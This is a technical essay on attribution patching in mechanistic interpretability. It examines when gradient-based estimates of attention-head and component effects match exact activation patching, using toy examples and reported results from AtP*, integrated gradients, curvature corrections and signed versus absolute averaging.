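No single slope in the table gives 0.675, but their average over the whole path does. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in a function is the integral of its slope:

$$M(r) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

In the example, the integral of $4\sigma(-4\xi)$ from 0 to 1 is $\log 2 - \log(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.675$. This is the principle behind integrated gradients, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) credits to a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points.

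The accuracy of the estimate depends on where those points are placed. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) divides the path into equal steps and takes the gradient in the middle of each. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps. With gradients taken at one end of each step, it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. In the sigmoid example, five gradients, one per step, give 0.669 when taken at the midpoints, 0.495 at the ends nearer the intact model, and 0.880 at the other ends.

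Integrating along one head's own path saves no compute, because two forward passes already give the exact quantity on the left of the equation. The popular version, EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024), therefore uses one path for all components. It moves the model's input in a straight line from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way. Every head's output changes at the same time, so a handful of runs can score all the heads.

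With a shared path, the integral is no longer guaranteed to be exact for each head, because that requires everything before and beside the head to stay fixed. Zhang and Wang therefore treat integrated gradients computed separately for each head as a different method from EAP-IG. The main reason to use a shared path is that it can still lead away from a region where the gradient is close to zero.

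### Saturated losses and attention weights

A function is saturated where it is nearly flat. The loss in the sigmoid example is saturated because the model already gives the right name a probability of 0.982, and making it slightly less certain raises the loss very little. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same problem in circuit discovery as a known failure of first-order scores for connections: where the loss is flat at the clean prompt, the gradient understates the effect of an intervention even if the connection is important.

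Measuring the logit difference itself removes this particular saturation. The metric is then $4\xi$, its slope is 4 everywhere, and all three linearization points give the exact answer. Kramár and colleagues note this advantage, but point out that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses, and that choice may be arbitrary when several are plausible.

On a single prompt, a saturated loss may have little effect on the ranking of heads. If two names share nearly all the probability, each head's loss gradient is its logit-difference gradient multiplied by the same small negative number, -0.018 here. All the gradients shrink by the same factor, so the heads keep their order. That may be why Kramár and colleagues found that using any of three metrics made little difference to their method's results on IOI in Pythia-12B.

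But the true effects on the loss do not shrink together. Suppose the difference of 4 comes from two heads that each contribute $+4$ and a third that contributes $-4$. Zeroing one of the supporting heads raises the loss by 0.675, while zeroing the opposing head lowers it by 0.018. The slope at one estimates these changes as $+0.072$ and $-0.072$, which are equal in absolute value, even though the first true effect is 38 times as large as the second.

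Attention weights saturate too. Each score that enters the softmax compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from an earlier one. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's score, measured relative to the others. Suppose this relative score is 5, which gives a weight of 0.993, and patching the key lowers the score to $-5$. The weight falls to 0.007, a change of $-0.987$. The slope at the original score is 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the change is $-0.066$, about fifteen times too small.

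Whether this matters depends on what the researcher replaces. Replacing a head's query or key changes its attention weights, so the estimate has to pass through that head's softmax. The head's output is computed after the softmax, so replacing it leaves those weights unchanged. Even if they were all close to 0 or 1, they would add no curvature to the head's output score.

Later heads, however, form their queries and keys from the altered residual stream, so their softmax functions lie between the replaced output and the metric. For example, if an IOI name mover's attention is saturated on the clean prompt, the gradient can understate the effect of an S-inhibition head's output, even though nothing in the S-inhibition head is saturated.

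Nanda also lists MLP activation functions and normalization steps as sources of error. The GELU function used in many MLPs is nearly flat for very negative inputs, so a neuron that is off on the starting prompt can have a gradient close to zero and still switch on after the patch. If the patch instead moves a neuron from a steep region into a flat one, the estimate is too large, which at worst causes a false positive.

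Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function is almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the metric, which depends on the whole network after the neuron. The activation function's curvature is therefore a poor way to correct the gradient estimate for a neuron. An attention head's output has no activation function of its own, since the model adds it directly to the residual stream, so this correction isn't available for heads.

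### Normalization and parallel changes

Each layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it. Roughly, normalization divides the stream by its length and keeps only its direction. Making a vector slightly longer does not change its direction, so the gradient through a normalization step is zero for any change parallel to the stream. This is correct for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

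Suppose a stream has two entries, $(10, 1)$, where one head supplies $(9, 0)$ and later layers read the second entry after normalization. The normalized second entry is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$. Zeroing the head leaves $(1, 1)$ and raises the normalized second entry to 0.71. The head wrote nothing into the second entry, but its large output made everything else in the stream smaller after normalization. The gradient at the original stream gives a rise of only 0.09, against a true rise of 0.61, because the head's output is almost parallel to the stream.

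The error is different when a patch turns the stream without changing its length. Suppose a patch replaces $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. The displacement is $(-1, 1)$, but the gradient ignores the part parallel to the stream, $-1$, so the estimated result is $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Nanda found this error when patching the whole residual stream. Little apart from normalization remains between the stream and the logits near the last layer, so the estimates there should have been almost perfect, but normalization made them very inaccurate.

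One remedy is to treat the length as a constant during the backward pass. In the second example this gives exactly $(0, 1)$. In the first it makes the estimate worse, because the second entry cannot change when the length is fixed, so the estimated rise is 0. Kramár and colleagues worked out when fixing the length helps in a model that only normalizes. It helps when the old and new vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It mostly hurts when the two vectors are close together.

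A single head usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so Kramár and colleagues advise against fixing the length for heads. Nanda also expects little trouble with heads, because two unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In Nanda's IOI experiment, the linear estimates were good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The most likely exception is a head with a very large constant output, because using a zero reference means removing that constant.

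### What AtP\* repairs

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects that attribution patching ranks low. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. They found two kinds of false negatives, and their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

The first kind comes from saturated attention, and many of the worst misses were at queries and keys. The fix is to compute the change in attention weights exactly, by combining the patched query or key with the other stored queries and keys and applying the softmax again. Multiplying this change by the gradient with respect to the attention weights gives the new estimate. In the example above, the fix would use the true change of $-0.987$ instead of $-0.066$. Applying the fix to all queries and keys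 takes less compute than two forward passes.

This fix does not change the scores of head outputs. Kramár and colleagues describe how to extend it to the connection from one head's output to a later head's query or key, which would cover the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. But the extension requires scoring pairs of components, and the extra computation grows with the length of the prompt.

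The second kind of miss can affect head outputs. Suppose a head's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is $-9$, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at $-9.9$, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

GradDrop fixes cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect above runs through just one layer, blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12, to make up for the pass that blocks the head itself, and the score is 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the head no longer looks negligible. GradDrop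 needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results.

Part of the evidence for the cancellation explanation comes from MLP neurons. Of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected in one test, two were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

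Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random subsets of components and estimating individual effects statistically. AtP\* improved on it, and most of the gain for attention components came from the query and key fix. Cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts, so GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many pairs.

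For sets of prompts, they recommend the query and key fix for attention components, and plain attribution patching for components that do not feed straight into a non-linearity. This seems to mean that a researcher who scores only head outputs should use the plain method. They also suggest checking for remaining misses by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them. All of this concerns ranking, and they did not assess how close the estimated effects were in size to the true ones.

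### Clean run or corrupted run

Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, and Nanda takes it on the corrupted one. The two gradients belong to different interventions. The first intervention moves a single head from its clean output to its corrupted one, and at the end of that path the other heads still have their clean inputs or respond to this one change. In the corrupted run, the whole model processes the corrupted prompt, so the gradient there describes restoring one clean output in an otherwise corrupted model.

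Two tiny models show how far apart the results can be. Each has two heads, with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ that are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first model the behaviour needs both heads, and the metric is $h_1 h_2$. In the second either head is enough, and the metric is $h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2$. The table gives the estimate for one head:

| Model | Clean gradient, head corrupted | Corrupted gradient, head restored | Gradient averaged while both heads go from clean to corrupted |
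| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both heads | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Needs either head | 0 | +1 | −½ |

The first two columns have no curvature error because each metric is linear in one head when the other is fixed. They differ because corrupting a head in the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that head's clean output, while restoring that output in the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. The last column, modelled on EAP-IG, divides the total change of $-1$ equally between the heads in both models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

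Claims of sufficiency on IOI need care when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. The logit difference then runs from a negative value to the matching positive one, so a patch that only destroys the model's preference for "John" recovers half of the difference. As Nanda points out, this recovery alone does not show that the head contributes any information in favour of "Mary".

Saturation also depends on the run. With the sigmoid loss, the slope per unit of logit difference is $-0.018$ when the model favours the right name by 4, and $-0.982$ when it favours the wrong name by 4. The loss for "Mary" is therefore 55 times steeper on the corrupted prompt, so one would expect the corrupted run to give better estimates.

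The evidence suggests the opposite. In their section on variants, Kramár and colleagues call restoring clean outputs "denoising" and say it may produce moderately different results. In an appendix, they report that AtP\* did notably worse in this direction on IOI and that they have no satisfactory explanation. Something else in the corrupted run must have mattered more than the steeper loss. Until someone identifies it, a ranking that works well in one direction is weak evidence for the other, even with the same model and prompts.

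### Start against midpoint in real models

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, directly compared gradients at the start and the midpoint. They mainly study interventions that copy a learned part of a model's state from one input to another. As a baseline, they copy the whole residual stream at a chosen place, and attribution patching is the linear estimate of the effect of that copy. Their metric is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, so a saturated loss does not affect the results.

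They began with the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Only the final normalization and the conversion to logits come after it, so copying this state from one prompt's run into another's changes the answer exactly as much as switching the whole prompt. Two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, therefore give the true effect. Most of their test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions. In those sets, averaging the start-point estimates over the two directions is the same as averaging the slopes at the two ends of one path, so the second-order errors cancel.

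A third-order error remains. To leading order, the midpoint estimate should have half as much of it as the average of the two end slopes, with the opposite sign. In the sigmoid example, the average is 1.036, which is 0.361 too high, and the midpoint is 0.198 too low, a ratio of $-0.55$, close to the predicted $-0.5$. Across thirteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither error was zero, with a median ratio of $-0.52$. (They left out Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits, after seeing its results.) Because the errors have opposite signs, giving the midpoint twice the weight of the average cancels most of the remaining error. In the sigmoid example, this gives 0.663, and the true value is 0.675.

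The midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect in each model. The start-point estimate had about twice the error, which was still small, partly because averaging over directions cancelled its second-order error. That second-order error would remain on a test set with pairs in only one direction.

That benefit disappears inside the network. Copying the state of a single word leaves the other positions unchanged, so the two directions of copying happen in different contexts, as they do for a single head, and their second-order errors need not cancel. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, the midpoint gradient was closer to the measured effect at 79% to 86% of the places tested, depending on the model. Replacing a head's output is usually a much smaller change than replacing a whole state, so moving the gradient to the midpoint should help less for heads.

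## How large the errors of linear estimates are

Nanda found linear estimates accurate for head outputs but inaccurate for whole residual streams, and Zhang and Wang later measured the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the median relative error was 5.1% for heads and 42.1% for the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, it was 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the residual stream.

Nanda suspected that normalization caused much of attribution patching's error on the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this directly by comparing GPT-2 Small with a copy fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and another copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Attribution patching on the residual stream was about equally inaccurate in all three. Removing normalization is therefore not enough to fix the estimates, and the network's other non-linear parts probably cause the remaining error.

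Zhang and Wang's results for MLP neurons fit their explanation less well. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons tested just before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons tested just after it. Replacing a neuron's value at either point changes the model in exactly the same way, but an estimate that starts before the function also approximates the function as a straight line. Although the two medians come from different samples, a gap this wide suggests that the activation function causes most of the error in estimates that start before it. The paper's general claim is that the rest of the network causes most of the error. The neuron results don't undermine this claim for heads, because a head's output has no activation function of its own.

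### Edges and a misleading slope

Syed and colleagues compared estimates with exact patches for edges (the connections from one component to a later one) in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The agreement was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded from this that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are.

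I don't think the slope shows this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. Dividing 0.531 by 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.02, so the estimates and the measured effects had almost equal spreads. Noise flattens the line whichever of the two is being predicted. A line that predicts the estimates from the measured effects would have a slope of $0.27 / 0.531 \approx 0.51$, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching makes effects look half as large as they are.

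The estimates for some individual edges were too high. Syed and colleagues gradually moved each of the worst outliers from its clean value to its corrupted value. The metric rose more and more slowly, so its initial slope overstated the total change.

These rather poor estimates were still useful. Syed and colleagues ranked edges by them and compared the ranking with circuits that earlier researchers had found. On two of three tasks, the ranking recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a much slower search that uses exact patches.

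### The five strongest heads

Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers fourteen combinations of model and task, using six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks are IOI, Greater-Than and factual completion. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt swaps the two names in IOI and replaces one early token with a random one in the other two tasks. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token.

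The main measure is the top-5 relative error. It is the average distance between the estimated and true effects for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects over all heads. If the true effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the estimates for the top five are off by 0.36 on average, the error is 18%.

The error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. On IOI, the error of plain attribution patching was between 15% and 22% in all five models tested, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. On factual completion it was between 42% and 69%.

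These errors are much larger than the same paper's medians of 4% to 7% for all heads. The measures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, but a median over all heads mostly describes heads that hardly matter. The paper's headline result, that a correction removes 72% to 90% of the error for heads, matches the medians. For the five strongest heads, the same correction removed 4% to 92% of the error, and in one case increased it.

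### Adding the curvature back

The correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The Hessian $H$ for a head output would be a very large matrix, but the software doesn't need to build it. It computes the gradient, takes its inner product with $\delta$, and differentiates the resulting scalar to get the vector $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. The inner product of this vector with $\delta$ gives the second-order term.

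Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives Zhang and Wang's reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|}$$

In the toy example with $M(a) = a^2$, moving from 3 to 0 has a score of $9/18 = 0.5$, and moving from 3 to 2 has a score of $1/6$. A high score means the part the estimate leaves out could be comparable in size to the estimate. In the earlier sigmoid example, where the estimate was about a ninth of the true effect, the score is almost 2.

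Even the second-order term can mislead when the step is long. Suppose the metric is $e^{-x}$ and a patch moves $x$ from 0 to 3. The true change is −0.95. The slope at the start gives −3, and adding the second-order term gives +1.5, which is further off and has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the path into equal steps and recomputes the corrected estimate for each one. With five steps, it gives −0.88 here.

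The table shows top-5 relative errors in percent. The last column shows the errors for integrated gradients along each head's own path, with ten gradients. Zhang and Wang thought this method required too much compute for Llama.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
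| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

In the first three rows, curvature accounts for most of the error, because correcting for it removes 60% to 84%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, one correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang give the same explanation as for the $e^{-x}$ example, that the patches are too long for a single second-order step.

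The last two rows still show errors of 41% and 64% with ten gradients, which is puzzling because integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of gradients grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with ten gradients and 18.47% with 35. If coarse steps were the problem, more steps should have reduced the error. Either these paths are extremely rough, or something other than curvature makes the scores differ from the measured effects. I would not treat the factual rows as a measurement of curvature error until someone explains this.

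### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for the five-step version. Patching a head gives its exact effect in one forward pass, which takes less compute than the extra backward pass that even a single correction needs. Per-head integrated gradients use ten gradients for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. That requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by Zhang and Wang's estimate, compared with 1,024 forward passes for exact patching. These methods are useful for finding where the error comes from, but exact patching is the better choice for someone who only wants the correct value.

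The correction saves compute only if many heads can share it. An appendix describes a shortcut that puts the displacements of all the heads into one Hessian-vector product and then separates out each head's part. The reported times are consistent with this shortcut, at 1.1 seconds per prompt for all components of GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.4 for plain attribution patching. But the shared product also includes the interactions between heads. In the earlier model where the behaviour needs both heads, the metric is $h_1 h_2$ and both outputs fall from 1 to 0. The plain estimate for one head is −1, which is exact because the metric is linear in each head's output. In the shared product, the other head's movement adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which changes the estimate to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The low errors on IOI suggest that such interactions were small there, or that Zhang and Wang computed those figures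 head by head.

The reliability score has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang propose to score every component and correct only those above a threshold, and they report that this captures 97% of the gain on IOI in GPT-2 Small with 28% of the computation. But the score's numerator is the absolute value of the correction, so once a researcher has scored a head, correcting it takes no further computation. The score makes more sense as a way to choose which heads to patch exactly.

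On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the components it did not flag also had errors above a half.

### Error by reference activation

All the errors in the last table are for patches from a corrupted prompt. Zhang and Wang also repeated the test with other reference activations. They estimated the effect of zeroing each head and, separately, of replacing its output with its output on another prompt. They then compared each estimate with the exact version of the same intervention. These are median errors in percent:

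| Model and task | Zero | Resampled | Zero, one correction | Resampled, one correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 13.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 9.4 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 19.2 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

In GPT-2 Small, the error was almost three times as large for zero as for resampled outputs. The difference was slight in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-410M the error was larger for resampled outputs. Zero might be expected to give larger errors in every model, since it can lie far from the head's normal outputs. Two additional runs gave small differences in that direction: 18.3% for zero against 16.1% for resampling in Gemma-2-2B, and 13.8% against 12.8% in Pythia-1B.

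Distance may be part of the explanation. On average, zero is further from a head's output than another randomly drawn output is only if the squared length of the head's mean output exceeds the output's variance. This could be true of more heads in GPT-2 than in Pythia. But the metric may also curve more in one direction than another, and the table doesn't include the distances needed to tell these explanations apart.

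With both references, the correction removed about 80% of the median error in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and between a third and a half in Pythia-410M. So curvature is a large part of the error whichever replacement a researcher chooses.

These percentages exclude the reference gap, because each estimate is compared with the true effect of its own kind of ablation. For the constant writer with output $(3, 0)$ in a model with a linear metric, the estimated effect is −3 for zeroing and 0 for resampling. Both estimates are exactly right, so both errors are 0%, although one implies that the head matters and the other implies that it doesn't. The 13.2% for GPT-2 Small therefore measures only how well a gradient predicts zero-ablation. If the same gradient score were used to predict resample ablation, the error could be many times larger.

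The table also leaves out the mean, which is closer on average to a head's outputs than zero or a random draw is. Its curvature errors could well be smaller for that reason, but these runs don't test this.

### Isolated heads and joint paths

Zhang and Wang's integrated gradients use a separate path for each head, so they estimate the effect of patching that head alone. EAP-IG moves everything along one joint path, so in the $h_1 h_2$ model it gives each head $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of $-1$, no matter how many gradients it uses.

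The isolated version estimates the right quantity for predicting single-head patches. It also mostly did better at choosing circuits in Zhang and Wang's tests on the MIB benchmark, although the joint version might be expected to do better there because a researcher replaces thousands of edges together. Their five-step correction, computed for each edge in isolation, beat EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG was far ahead on one measure and level on the other.

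GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, departs further from the single-head effect. When an attention score falls, the softmax function moves weight to other positions, which may partly make up for the loss. This compensation can make important components look weak, so GIM removes it from the backward pass. In Zhang and Wang's top-5 test, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its error was 54.71%, three times that of plain attribution patching. Zhang and Wang attribute its poor results on single heads to its goal of finding circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. The higher error makes sense, because the later softmax functions do compensate in an exact patch of one head, and a gradient without that term is no longer the slope of the metric.

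In a smaller comparison in the same paper, using 20 prompts and the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM did better, reducing the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. A single curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. GIM may help with typical heads while distorting the strongest ones. The comparison also lists AtP\* at 2.9%, but that figure comes from Zhang and Wang's own reimplementation, and their description of GradDrop does not match the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues.

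Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It also changes the backward pass, replacing the gradient with coefficients from a set of propagation rules. Zhang and Wang left it out because it works at a different level of detail, so their results don't show how accurate it is for single heads.

### Head 4.11

An error of this kind can push an important head far down the ranking. On 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, patching head 4.11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

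Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head and attribute the error to an interaction between duplicate detection and the swapped names. The label appears to be wrong. Wang and colleagues found 4.11 by looking for heads that feed the keys of the induction heads, and they classify it as a previous token head because it attends mainly to the token before. Zhang and Wang's own plot fits this better, since they describe its attention as a diagonal pattern. (They also call 10.7 a name mover and 9.9 a negative one, which is the wrong way round.)

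The numbers hold whether or not the head is correctly labeled a previous token head, but a plausible explanation for such a low estimate assumes that it is. A previous token head affects the answer through a long chain of induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads. Two of the links run through a softmax, and either could be saturated, which could make the estimate this low. Nobody has traced this particular error through the circuit.

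The estimated top 15, 20 and 26 heads contained 14, 19 and 25 of the true top 15, 20 and 26. Head 4.11 was the only one missing each time. A researcher who ran exact patches on only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would not have tested it. Extending the list to 30 would have included it, while still testing only a fifth of all heads.

### Good correlations and bad cut-offs

Zhang and Wang also compared whole rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of head pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Between attribution patching and exact patching, $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 on IOI in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual completion in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching therefore put between 68% and 86% of pairs in the same order as exact patching.

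A case such as 4.11 barely affects a measure like this. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and moving one head from 7th to 27th reverses only 20 of them, which lowers $\tau$ by 0.004. The curvature correction that brought 4.11 back to 12th changed $\tau$ only from 0.568 to 0.567.

A linear estimate can also have a low rank correlation with the real effects and still identify the heads with the largest effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compares the linear estimate of patching in a head's clean mean with the real patch, across the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The rank correlation was only 0.60, but the ordinary correlation, which gives large effects more weight, was 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. The two rankings differed mostly in the order of heads that do very little, which may also be true in Li and Janson's comparison of ablations. For choosing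 heads to study, the relevant figure is the overlap between the two rankings at the intended cut-off.

Some misranked heads may even be useful to find. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when a main name mover fails. Nanda noticed that their response to a patch can be strong partway along the path and then mostly cancel by the end. The exact effect is then close to zero, but the slope at the start is large, so the estimate highlights a head that exact patching would miss.

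### Checking a sample

The accuracy of linear estimates on one model is weak evidence of their accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies attribution patching to two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It estimates the effects of whole attention layers' outputs rather than single heads. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$. The worst errors in $\pi_{0.5}$ came from reversing a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right". On those prompts, the estimates for four layers were slightly above zero, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out those prompts raised the correlation only to 0.097. The metric was the same in both models, so it alone can't explain the difference.

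A few exact patches would reveal a failure like that, and Zhang and colleagues also use such patches to correct the other estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on regularities in the errors. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to be similar from prompt to prompt.

One way to correct the estimates on a single prompt is to measure the errors for a small sample of components and add the median error to every unchecked estimate. The remaining compute time goes to exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for exact patches alone. The sample has to be representative, because adding the median error of the largest estimates instead gave worse results than adding nothing in eight of nine settings.

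For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts and applied it to the head's average effect on new prompts. On factual completion in two Qwen models, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. They think this happened because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and a head's error on those prompts may not resemble its error on the rest.

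## What averaging over examples does to the scores

Importance scores are usually averages over many prompts, and the result depends on whether the signs are kept. Suppose removing head A raises the loss by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, while removing head B raises it by 0.4 on both:

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average with signs | Average of absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
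| A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Removing head A leaves the average loss unchanged and removing head B raises it, yet A has the larger absolute score. The signed average describes how much removing a head would raise the loss overall, while the absolute average describes how strongly the head affects individual prompts.

Researchers use both signed and absolute averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the quantity to be estimated in circuit discovery as an average of signed effects. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) averages its attribution scores directly over a batch of prompts. Syed and colleagues and Michel and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. Michel and colleagues call this step "crucial", because large positive and negative contributions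 could otherwise cancel. The reason for it is stronger on the training loss, where the signed average tends to be zero for every head.

### Why the signed average vanishes

A head computes its output by multiplying an average of value vectors by its output matrix. Scaling the output by a mask $\xi$ therefore has the same effect as scaling every entry $w_{ij}$ of that matrix by $\xi$. The mask isn't a trained parameter, but the matrix is. With $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ for the average training loss,

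$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a)\big] = \frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial \xi}\Big|_{\xi=1} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

Training moves the weights toward a stationary point, where the slope of the average loss is zero for every weight. Every term on the right-hand side is then zero, so the signed mask gradient averages to zero over the training distribution, no matter how important the head is. If the average were negative, training could have lowered the loss by making the head's output slightly larger.

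The expected effect of zero-ablation then has no first-order part:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(a)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[a^\top H a\big]$$

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, start from this second-order term to prune heads and MLP units from fine-tuned BERT models. They drop the first-order term because the model should have converged to a local minimum. But they hold the weights constant and vary only the masks, so their argument depends on the link between masks and weights given above.

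To avoid computing $H$, they score each head by its average squared mask gradient. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues had derived half of this average as an estimate of the rise in loss in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018), which covers networks that predict where people look in an image. The estimate equals the second-order term if the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Theis and colleagues found that adding the first-order term made their pruning worse.

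The earlier example of a choice between two names shows what the signed average misses. One head supplied the whole logit difference of 4, so the model gave its preferred name a probability of 0.982. Now suppose that this name is right on exactly 98.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the gradient estimate is that zeroing the head raises the loss by 0.072. On the other 1.8%, the model is confidently wrong, and the estimate is a fall of 3.93. Weighted by how often they occur, the two cancel exactly. The table compares this head with one that supplies a difference of 2 in the same way:

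| Logit difference from the head | Prompts where it is right | Signed average | Average absolute value | Half the average square | True rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.603 |

The absolute and squared scores are positive, but they rank the two heads in the wrong order. The more confident head is nearly always right, so its gradient is usually very small. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) explains that second-order scores make such errors because the expansion is valid for tiny changes, while pruning often makes large ones.

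### The same argument for the mean

Adding a fixed vector $k$ to a head's output at every position has the same effect as adding $k$ to the attention layer's output bias. If the model has such a bias and training has brought its slopes to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t \nabla_t \mathcal{L} \cdot k\Big] = 0$$

where $\nabla_t \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at position $t$. Now let $k$ be $\mu$, a single mean output used at every position. The sum is then the reference gap between the zero and mean estimates, so the signed gap averages to zero as well. Both estimates have an average of zero for every head, including a constant writer whose removal would badly damage the model. The exact effects of zero-ablation and mean-ablation can still differ, but on average the difference comes entirely from curvature.

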